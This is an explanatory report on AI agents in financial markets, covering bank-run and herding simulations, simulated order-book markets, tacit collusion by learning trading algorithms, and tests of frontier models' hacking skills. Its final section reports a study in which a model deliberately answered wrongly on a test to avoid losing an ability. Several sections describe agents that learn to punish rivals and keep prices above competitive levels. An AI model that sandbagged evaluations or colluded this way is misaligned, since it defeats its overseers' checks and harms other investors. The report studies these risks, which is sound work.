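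Results from experiments closer to finance are also mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, cites an experiment, Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. According to the survey, nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), language models played depositors during the US bank failures of 2023. In the simulation, 81 percent of uninsured depositors and 35 percent of insured ones withdrew. If customers' agents behaved like these simulated depositors, deposit insurance would slow a run but not stop it.

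Some evidence also comes from agents that trade real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a 21-day tournament in which AI agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens. In the largest wave of selling, agents made 438 sales of one token, typically 9.5 seconds apart. The paper compares this to herding, but the timing alone cannot establish that agents copied each other, because they may have reacted separately to the same fall in price.

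### Shared errors without herding

The Federal Reserve experiment gave every participant a separate signal. If eight traders each have an independent 30 percent chance of getting a wrong signal, the chance that all eight are wrong is

0.3⁸ ≈ 0.00007

or about 1 in 15,000. If all eight instead took their signal from one shared model that is also wrong 30 percent of the time, they would all be wrong together 30 percent of the time. Each could follow its signal faithfully and count as "rational" in Hansen and Lee's table. Hansen and Lee recognise that using AI to interpret information could make signals more alike, but their experiment does not measure this.

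One of their own tests shows a shared error. They changed the colours that stood for the signals, which had been white for good and blue for bad. Using green for good and red for bad made little difference. When red meant good and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected, so a newer model may avoid this particular mistake.

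If Claude 3.5 had run every agent in a market, all of them would have traded in the wrong direction without copying one another. In their main results, Hansen and Lee average across four models, which gives an error rate of 25 percent. That average reasonably summarizes a market that uses the four models equally, but it would greatly understate the danger in one where most firms use the same model.

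*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) describes a way to study shared models more directly. Its agents choose between two sides and do better on the less crowded one. Some run on a leading model and the rest on a smaller one from the same family. By changing the proportions, the researchers can measure whether agents with the same model crowd onto one side, though none knows which model the others use.

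### Using experiments before agents go live

Firms can run experiments like these before customers use an agent, which could give them weeks or months of warning. A fund company could have 30 copies of an agent play the withdrawal game and record how many withdraw at each level of θ. It could repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model. If the share of copies withdrawing at a θ of 0.6 rose from 20 percent to 80 percent, the company could hold more cash or delay the update.

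Testers would need to vary the wording of the test. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", their language-model investors withdrew less often. A third version, which described the fund in ordinary language without the formula, produced results close to the original. A company that tested only the abstract wording would therefore have underestimated how often agents withdraw when told they are dealing with money.

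Even a well-designed test would leave out much that matters in practice. Real agents can search for news, remember earlier losses and follow instructions the fund company has never seen. Their owners may also use different models, but Anand and colleagues did not test language-model and Q-learning investors in the same fund. Steady results for each type alone would not rule out a run in a mixed group, because withdrawals by one type could push the other past its break-even point.

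## Simulated markets populated by AI traders

The Federal Reserve and ECB experiments recorded the choices of AI investors. In a simulated market, the agents' choices also move prices, which affect what the agents do next. Researchers can see whether a wave of selling grows into a crash or dies out, then rerun the same events with different agents.

### How a simulated market works

Most simulated markets collect their agents' offers in an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and waits in the book until someone matches it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available.

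The market also needs a rule that turns orders into prices. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) matches orders one by one, as a stock exchange does, and takes the price from the latest trade. Other researchers either gather all the orders in a round and trade them at the single price that lets the most shares change hands, or calculate the price from a formula.

Researchers usually choose an asset whose true value they know, so that they can measure how wrong the price is. Lopez-Lira's share pays an average dividend of $1.40 a round, and cash earns 5 percent a round, so

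value = $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28

At $28, the share pays the same average return as cash. Nobody can calculate the value of a real company's shares this precisely.

Lopez-Lira's basic market has eight agents, each with 10,000 shares and $1 million in cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o makes all their decisions, but each agent has its own role. A value investor buys when the price is below the share's value, a momentum trader follows price trends, and a market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, earning the difference. The agents trade in 15 to 20 rounds because language models are too slow for continuous trading. The program shuffles the agents' turns in every round so that none always goes first.

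### One trading round

One of Lopez-Lira's agents has the role "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." Its fourth round goes as follows:

1. The program sends the agent its role and the state of the market. The last price was $29. Buyers are offering $28 for 1,900 shares, while sellers want $29 for 4,400 shares and $29.50 for another 1,000. The agent also sees its own holdings, recent prices, the dividend and the interest rate, but not the share's value.
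2. The agent replies in a fixed format. It calculates a value of $28, predicts that the price will stay at $29, and offers to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.
3. The program checks that the agent owns enough shares, because it does not allow short selling.
4. No buyer is offering $29.50, so the order joins the book behind the 1,000 shares already on sale at that price.

The order trades only if enough buyers arrive. Suppose another agent sends a market order to buy 6,000 shares. It gets 4,400 shares at $29, the 1,000 offered earlier at $29.50, and 600 of the speculator's shares at the same price. The last price is now $29.50, and every agent will see it in the next round.

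The speculator's answer is slightly inconsistent. It expected the price to stay at $29, but its order could trade only if the price rose.

### Bubbles and obedience

Lopez-Lira started one market with the share priced at $14, half its value of $28, and another at $56, twice its value. The first price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds. The second stayed well above $28, and many agents continued to overestimate the share's value.

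This suggests that AI traders correct low prices better than high ones, but the choice of agents could explain the difference. Two of the eight had instructions to be optimistic, and none to be pessimistic. Overpricing also did not last in every run. The speculator's prompt shows a market that opened at $56 and fell to $28 after one round.

The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. Lopez-Lira also varied the share's price from 0.1 to 3.5 times its value while keeping everything else the same. Value investors mostly bought when the price was below the value and sold when it was above, and momentum traders responded less to the difference between price and value.

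AI traders' obedience to their instructions could make a crash worse. A person who keeps losing money may abandon a strategy, but an agent told to sell falling shares might keep selling until it has none left.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents haggled over books on behalf of the company's employees, and the choice of model affected their negotiating results more than the instructions did. A simulation of real trading agents would therefore need to match both their models and their instructions.

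### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulated market of their own. The Bank for International Settlements launched BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Its agents will act as portfolio managers, who decide how to divide money among investments. The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists five aims:

1. Observe how agents based on language models behave in market-like conditions.
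2. Compare them with agents that follow fixed rules.
3. Identify what causes correlated behaviour.
4. Examine whether stress and uncertainty amplify its effects.
5. Explore interventions that could change the agents' behaviour.

Comparing language-model agents with rule-based ones could show what language models add to a market's problems. For example, a rule-based manager might always keep 60 percent of its money in shares, which means buying more after they fall. If language-model managers took its place and sold after the same fall, prices would lose the support of that buying. But a manager with a rule to cut its losses would also sell, so the result depends on which rules the researchers choose.

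Changing the agents' model, the news they receive or their loss limits one at a time would help separate the causes of correlated behaviour. BIS says the project will study how agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

The project is due to produce a working prototype and a report, but BIS had published no results by early December 2026. Portfolio allocation is a fairly slow activity, so the results may be of little use for understanding crashes that take minutes.

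### Comparisons with human traders

A simulation is valid for a particular purpose if its results are a good guide to what would happen in reality. Researchers can most easily check AI traders against people, because economists have run market experiments with human traders for decades. People in these experiments often push an asset's price far above its value, even though they could calculate that value.

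*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with 19 groups of people trading a share worth 14, and found that most of the models did not produce price bubbles. The average human price was typically wrong by about 21, while the typical error was about 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, and less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded further below the share's value than people ever did. Henning and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use these models to stand in for human traders.

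*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found more human-like behavior in a similar market with 14 models. On average, prices rose above the share's value and then fell back. Like many human investors, the agents tended to sell shares that had gained value and expected recent price rises to continue.

Large differences between the models help reconcile these two results. In Ouyang and Sui's experiment, the typical pricing error was about 11 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. An average across models therefore depends heavily on which ones it includes.

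Technical settings also affect how simulated markets behave. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast prices. The models followed trends in the same kind of market where people did, but their strategies varied less. GPT-4's markets settled when the agents could see their reasoning from the previous three rounds, but not when they could see it from only one. In one GPT-3.5 market, a bubble stopped growing when an agent wrote that the price would rise but submitted a lower forecast. The researchers attribute this to random variation in the model's output.

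Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where forecasts determine the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset is worth 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 600, the price is about 574, so very high forecasts nearly come true. Saxena and colleagues counted it as a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

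| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Qwen3-14B formed bubbles about as often as people did, and prices rose about as high, but its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly. It stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning mode.

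Markets with several models were much less predictable. Saxena and colleagues ran a market 50 times with six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. About half of the runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods. In another test, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each joined five Qwen3-14B agents. Both stopped forecasting a price of 60 and began to follow the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the other agents but made the price swings larger. The market was stable when Gemini 3 Flash traded only with copies of itself, so a firm that tested it only that way would have missed this effect.

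### Imitating people or forecasting AI traders

Researchers might use AI agents in place of people, for example to find out how human investors would respond to a new trading rule. A model that doesn't reproduce human bubbles is seriously flawed for that purpose. Even one that forms bubbles as often as people do could mislead researchers about how quickly prices would recover.

But a supervisor who wants to forecast what AI traders will do should test whether a simulated copy places the same orders as the agent a firm actually runs, not whether it makes human mistakes. If the firm's agent prices shares accurately, the copy should too. The copy would need the same model version, instructions, data, memory and limits. Ouyang and Sui note that commercial trading systems often use reinforcement learning (training by reward) or specially trained models, which may behave differently from the general-purpose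 models in these experiments.

There are still few professional AI traders to compare simulated ones with. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while. Retail investors may be adopting AI traders faster. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026.

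A trial at the University of Hong Kong could provide some data for checking these simulations. The university reports that ten AI agents began trading in April 2026 with the same starting capital, tools and live market data. Researchers could give simulated copies of the agents the prices and news from the trial, then compare the copies' orders with the originals'. But a close match on calm days would not show that the copies would also match in a crash.

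### An experiment to locate a risk

Researchers could test whether dependence on one model makes a market more fragile by varying the share of agents that use the model while keeping the rest of the market the same. The closest existing experiment is in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

One study replaced the random traders in a simulated market with agents running on the same language model, in steps of 20 percentage points. When the agents read neutral commentary, prices followed the asset's value more closely as the share of AI agents rose, but price swings also grew. When every agent instead read commentary saying that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors in a market made up entirely of AI agents were five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

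This is good evidence that a shared source of information can cause otherwise accurate traders to introduce errors. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because the number of AI agents rose together with the model's share. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how closely the agents follow instructions.

A better experiment would use 100 AI agents throughout and change only the models they run on:

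1. Build an order book with some rule-based buyers and sellers, and keep their rules the same in every run.
2. Add the 100 AI agents, with fixed roles, cash and instructions.
3. Run 20 of them on model A and spread the rest across many other models. Then raise A's share to 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent.
4. Put each mixture through the same events, such as an ambiguous headline, a real fall in the asset's value and a large forced sale.
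5. Repeat each combination at least 50 times.

Repeating a simulation matters because crashes may be rare. If a crash occurs in 10 percent of runs, the chance of seeing none is 59 percent with five runs and 0.5 percent with 50. Ross and colleagues used three runs for each setting in their test of misleading commentary.

The researchers would record how far the price falls from each peak to the lowest price that follows, and how correlated the agents' orders are. They should first subtract each agent's normal response to changes in the asset's value, since good traders will all sell when an asset becomes less valuable. Ross and colleagues make a similar adjustment.

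Even a low correlation can have a large effect. Suppose each of N agents buys or sells one share with equal probability. The typical gap between purchases and sales is

√[N + N(N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' orders. For 100 agents, the gap is 10 shares if they act independently, about 33 if ρ is 0.1, and about 71 if ρ is 0.5. An order book with offers for 50 shares near the current price could usually absorb the first two, but often not the third.

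Researchers also need to record which agents trade, because a model's share of agents can differ greatly from its share of orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added explanations to a factual announcement of layoffs, the share of orders from Mistral's agents rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, a change that a supervisor could not have detected by counting the installed models.

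### What would count as a warning

Average correlation will rise with model A's share even if nothing dangerous happens, because more pairs of agents will share a model. Suppose two agents on model A have a correlation of 0.4 and any other pair has 0.05. If A's share is s, the average is about

0.4s² + 0.05(1 − s²)

The table uses this formula for the correlations. The price falls are invented to show what a warning might look like.

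| Agents on model A | Average correlation | Median price fall | Fall exceeded in 5% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.06 | 5% | 8% |
| 40% | 0.11 | 5% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.18 | 6% | 19% |
| 80% | 0.27 | 7% | 30% |

The worst price falls nearly double as the share of agents using model A rises from 40 to 60 percent, which is a warning sign even though the median fall barely changes. The warning would be more convincing if the jump also appeared with differently worded headlines and a deeper order book. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with model B in place of model A. If the jump disappeared, the problem would probably be model A itself. If it remained, the problem would probably be that so many agents share any one model. Higher correlation between agents without deeper falls would not be a warning, because the agents might all be right at the same time.

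Wang and Saxena also found that AI agents can deepen a crash, although they varied whether the agents were present rather than one model's share. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a simulated crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Automatic trading halts and strict loss limits outside the model removed the effect, so researchers can also use simulated markets to compare safeguards.

Firms or supervisors could get months of warning by running this experiment before a new model reaches trading customers, or while its share of the market is still growing.

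The 60 percent threshold would not transfer to a real market, because it depends on how many offers the researchers put in the order book. The size of the falls would not transfer either. A real fall could be deeper if market makers withdrew their offers and lenders forced funds to sell, or shallower if exchanges halted trading and people stepped in to buy. Simulated rounds do not correspond to seconds or days, and agents in real markets cannot calculate a share's value from a known dividend.

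A finding that one model deepens market falls more than another is more likely to carry over to real markets, if the test used the versions and instructions that firms run. An update could still change the result, as the difference between the two Llama models shows.

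## Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Simulated markets can also reveal harms slower than a crash, such as tacit collusion, in which traders keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between them. If the few traders who know most about an asset stop competing hard with each other, they earn more and everyone else gets worse prices.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a day when they compete and 17 a day when both keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts its rival might earn 25 for one day, a gain of 8. If the rival then charges competitive prices for two days, the undercutting firm loses 14, so it would have done better to keep its price high. Neither firm has to send a message, because each can see the other's prices and learn what follows a price cut.

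Algorithms that learn by trial and error, such as the Q-learning investors in the ECB's fund experiment, can discover this without instructions to cooperate. Researchers measure the result with the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms do as well as a monopolist. If each firm would earn 20 a day under a monopoly, the two firms above have a profit gain of (17 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.7.

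### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

The best-known early evidence comes from simulated product markets rather than financial ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing products. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices and started with no knowledge of the market. A session ended when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the learning settings the researchers tried, and 0.85 in the one they studied most closely.

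High profits could mean that the algorithms had failed to find better prices. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the undercutting algorithm's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent, and more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, made only slightly more than competitive profits.

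### A market with informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended this work to financial markets. Their market has four kinds of participants:

- **Informed speculators**, such as quantitative hedge funds, know what the asset will be worth at the end of the round.
- **Noise traders** buy and sell at random, for example because they need cash.
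- **Investors who ignore news** buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.
- **A market maker** sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

Speculators in this market collude by placing smaller orders. Suppose an asset is usually worth 100, but two speculators know that this one is worth 112. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 1. Leaving out the random orders, each speculator earns

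(112 − price) × shares bought

| What the speculators do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 400 each | 108 | 1,600 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 300 each | 106 | 1,800 each |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 300 and 450 | 107.50 | 1,350 and 2,025 |

By holding back, the speculators keep the price further from the asset's true value of 112, so other investors learn less from the price. The table also shows that a high profit gain can amount to fairly little money. A profit gain of 0.75 would raise each speculator's profit from 1,600 to 1,750, or by about 9 percent.

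Dou and colleagues used two Q-learning algorithms as the speculators. In each round, the algorithms saw the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and each session continued until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for a million rounds. The algorithms earned more than they would have by competing, at every level of random trading. Each earned about 54 per round whether random trading was very light or heavy, but they did so in different ways in the two cases.

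### Punishment in calm markets

When random trading is light, the price shows how aggressively the speculators traded in the last round. The algorithms learned to place small orders after moderate price moves and large ones after unusually strong moves. The large orders act as a punishment, although the algorithms had no concept of punishment and had only learned which orders earned the most after which prices.

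The average profit gain was about 0.75. Dou and colleagues tested the explanation by adding unexpected random orders that moved the price. When the extra order was 0.25 percent of a speculator's typical order, the algorithms did not respond. After extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent, they traded aggressively in the next round, to a similar degree in each case, and then eased off. When the researchers stopped showing the algorithms the previous price, the profit gain fell to zero.

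Punishment also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from orders. Speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and random orders hide their trades.

### A shared learning bias in noisy markets

When random trading was heavy, the algorithms stopped punishing each other, but their profits stayed high because they had learned to undervalue large orders.

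Trading algorithms that learn from past results tend to abandon large orders, even when those orders would be profitable on average, because large orders are more exposed to random price moves. If random buying raises the price by 5, it costs a speculator 2,250 on an order of 450 shares but only 1,500 on an order of 300. After a large loss, the algorithm lowers its estimate of what the large order earns and stops placing it, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky profit can make the estimate too high, but the algorithm then repeats the order and corrects the error.

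Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. It resembles the hot stove effect that made the ECB's Q-learning investors withdraw from sound funds, except that here the shared mistake raises both algorithms' profits above what they would earn by competing. Each would earn even more by trading more aggressively while the other held back.

| | Punishment | Shared learning bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it appears | Light random trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
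| Effect of more random trading | Profit gain falls | Profit gain rises |
| Effect of caring less about future profits | Profit gain falls | Little change |

The bias matters only if the traders share it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders as long as their errors are independent, which they may not be when the traders are agents that share training data or a model.

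### The forced-deviation test

An investigator with access to the algorithms can look for punishment before other investors lose money. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a careful version of the test:

1. Copy the market and its agents, including the random numbers that will affect them later.
2. In one copy, force an agent to cut its price or trade more aggressively for one round.
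3. Run both copies and compare how the rival behaves.
4. Compare the deviating agent's total profit in the two copies.

Competing firms also respond to price cuts, so a lower price from the rival is not necessarily a punishment. In the pricing market that Tran and Yu used, a firm maximizing only its current profit would match 29 to 44 percent of a rival's cut. The investigator therefore has to look for a stronger response than that.

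An investigator who looks only for punishment would wrongly conclude that traders with a shared learning bias are competing, because these traders do not punish a rival for trading aggressively. When Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade aggressively in the noisy market, it gained and its rival lost, but both went back to trading as before in the next round. Tran and Yu also found that Q-learning traders did not respond to a rival's deviation, although the deviating trader earned an extra 23 percent of one round's competitive profit.

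The profit comparison in step 4 can correct this mistake. Competing traders are already placing their most profitable orders, so forcing one of them to deviate should not increase its profit.

| What explains the traders' behaviour | Does the rival punish a deviation? | Does the deviation pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | No | No |
| Punishment | Yes | No |
| Shared learning bias | No | Yes |

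A profitable deviation that goes unpunished shows that a trader is holding back, but the reason might be a cautious rule that its owner wrote. For Q-learning traders, the investigator could retrain the algorithm so that it also updates its estimates for orders it did not place. Tran and Yu found that these extra updates removed the bias.

A firm could run the test before using an algorithm, which might give months of warning. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' algorithms and test them in a copy of the market, something they cannot do with human managers. But the copy would have to be realistic and include the rivals' algorithms. A one-round test could also miss an algorithm that punishes only large or repeated deviations.

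### What prices reveal to outsiders

Someone without access to the algorithms can observe only prices, order flow and spreads (the gaps between buying and selling prices). In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, more collusion meant larger pricing errors and a market less able to absorb orders. A supervisor could look for prices that repeatedly move too little before good or bad news comes out, especially where a few algorithmic firms do most of the informed trading.

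However, such prices can have innocent explanations. In the earlier example, an outsider would see the two speculators buy 600 shares at 106. If they had believed the asset was worth 109 instead of 112, they would have bought the same number of shares at the same price while competing fully. The outsider cannot tell the two cases apart without knowing what the speculators believed. If the asset repeatedly turned out to be worth more than their orders would imply under competition, collusion would become more plausible, but excessive caution could produce the same pattern.

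Correlated prices are also weak evidence of collusion. An earlier study of language-model pricing agents treated the link between a firm's price and its rival's previous price as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same link with a model they had told to consider only current profit.

A regulator whose records identify each trader could compare periods with more and less random trading. If the informed traders' excess profits shrank when there was more random trading, punishment would be the more likely explanation. If those profits grew, a learning bias would be more likely. This comparison would probably need months of data and a good estimate of competitive profits, so it is more useful for choosing which algorithms to examine than for proving collusion.

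### Experiments with language-model agents

The evidence on language models given instructions but no special training is fairly reassuring. Tran and Yu tested 13 of them as traders or price-setters. None of the traders punished a rival unless told to, and they earned competitive profits or less. Of nine pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

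Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. It settled near competitive prices when it trained against copies of itself, but it learned to keep prices high when its training rival copied its last price or repeatedly undercut it.

The researchers then paired each of these two high-price versions with a copy of itself. Both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit and charged almost identical prices. The version trained against the copying rival ignored a 10 percent price cut, so the cut was profitable. The version trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, so the cut lost money. However, this happened in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

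The model was trained only to earn more against a rival that kept undercutting it, but it enforced high prices when it competed against a copy of itself. A firm could therefore unintentionally create an agent that punishes rivals. Competing firms could also end up using copies of the same agent if they bought their pricing agents from one supplier.

What the agents wrote was a poor guide to how they behaved. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Other models did so in up to 16 percent of theirs but never retaliated, so an investigator who relied on reasoning traces could accuse the wrong agent.

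### How likely is this in real markets?

Officials have warned about algorithmic collusion but have not reported a case in live trading. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) said that trading by AI agents may promote collusion and be hard for regulators to detect. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2025) warned that agents told to maximise profit may converge on coordinated market manipulation.

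One reason for doubt is that the algorithms learn slowly. At typical settings, the pricing algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, and the trading algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of US trading days. At one round per millisecond, 20 million rounds would take less than one trading day, but 50 billion would still take more than eight years.

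Firms can avoid much of this delay by training algorithms in simulations, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. Newer methods may also be faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work in which pricing algorithms reached high prices with much less training than Q-learning needs. But punishment learned in a simulation may not work against a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A learning bias would probably carry over to new rivals more easily, because it does not depend on coordination with a particular one.

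Real markets also have more competitors. The pricing algorithms' profit gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, and to below 0.6 when a firm entered and left at random. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine speculators and found that the profit gain generally fell as more were added. This is good reason to doubt that algorithms could collude when trading a large company's shares, because thousands of firms trade them. The risk is more plausible in a specialised market where only a few firms have the same information.

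Random trading makes punishment harder, but the results of Dou and colleagues suggest that a learning bias could replace punishment. Another objection is that a biased algorithm forgoes profit, and Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop algorithms that performed badly. In the example, a speculator could increase its profit from 1,800 to 2,025 by placing larger orders, and a competent firm might discover this by testing them.

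Dou and colleagues reply that the bias is a general feature of reinforcement learning and persists in sophisticated settings. In their experiments, the algorithms tried each order more than a million times on average through random exploration alone. But each new result counted for 1 percent of the updated estimate, so the estimate mostly reflected the last few hundred attempts. A firm that kept and averaged all its results could probably detect the mistake. The bias is therefore most likely to last where firms rarely check the orders their algorithms have abandoned.

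The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. The speculators know the asset's exact value, trade a new asset in each round and use the same learning method. These experiments show that algorithms can learn not to compete under certain conditions, but they cannot show how often trading firms meet those conditions.

### What the law requires as proof

Competition law mainly targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, including in financial markets. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar behaviour alone is not enough. EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but allows firms to respond independently to what their rivals do.

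Messages between traders can show that their firms chose to coordinate. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads wide. The US Justice Department later brought a case against 24 firms, using recorded phone calls between traders as evidence. Investigators would find no such calls between algorithms that had learned separately not to compete.

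A forced-deviation test could partly fill this gap. It can show that an algorithm punishes rivals, but not that its owner made an agreement with another firm. The case against the owner might be stronger if the owner had seen the test result and used the algorithm anyway. If the algorithms avoided competing because of a shared learning bias, an investigator would find neither messages nor punishment.

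Market-abuse law only partly covers this behaviour. US manipulation cases generally require proof of intent, but the EU's Market Abuse Regulation can apply without it, for instance if orders give misleading signals or keep a price at an artificial level. Even so, a speculator who buys 300 shares instead of 400 has not clearly misled anyone, since traders have no general duty to act on everything they know.

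In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Brown criticises the trading study, asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a serious objection to punishing the firms under current law, but a less convincing reason to ignore the behaviour, because other investors get worse prices whatever the algorithms' owners intended.

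Regulators could restrict the algorithms instead of trying to prove an agreement, but a rule that stops algorithms from punishing each other could make the learning bias worse. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity may do this. Regulators would therefore need to test whether a proposed limit makes the algorithms compete harder, as well as whether it stops the punishment.

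## Testing new AI models for what attackers could do with them

Criminals will not hand over their algorithms for testing, as regulators can require trading firms to do. But many attackers will use general-purpose AI models that anyone can buy or download, so a government can test those models first and warn banks about what it finds.

The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model Federal Reserve Governor Cook later cited for finding hidden software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Governments wanted independent evidence of what the model could do, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, received early access. It had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

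### What the institute tested

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text in a deliberately flawed computer system, and the model has to retrieve it. Each exercise tests a specific skill at a level from novice to expert. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025.

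A real break-in combines many skills over hours or weeks, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. The main one simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not finish a second range, which simulates industrial systems. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

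Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. But even a modest rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This figure would not hold at a well-run bank, where the first failed attempt could alert the security team. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

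That uncertainty should reassure banks less now than it did in April. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" if it had the right tools and access, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. AISI's test may also have understated what Mythos could do, because AISI limited each attempt on the ranges to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and results were still improving at that limit.

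### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored well. A model that did the same in a hacking test would look safer than it was.

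A model cannot fake success in the same way, because it has to complete the 32 steps. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has the skill, while a low score could mean that it lacked the skill, held back or refused to help. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's exercises until the testers asked again. A supervisor should treat a test result as the minimum an attacker could achieve on that kind of system.

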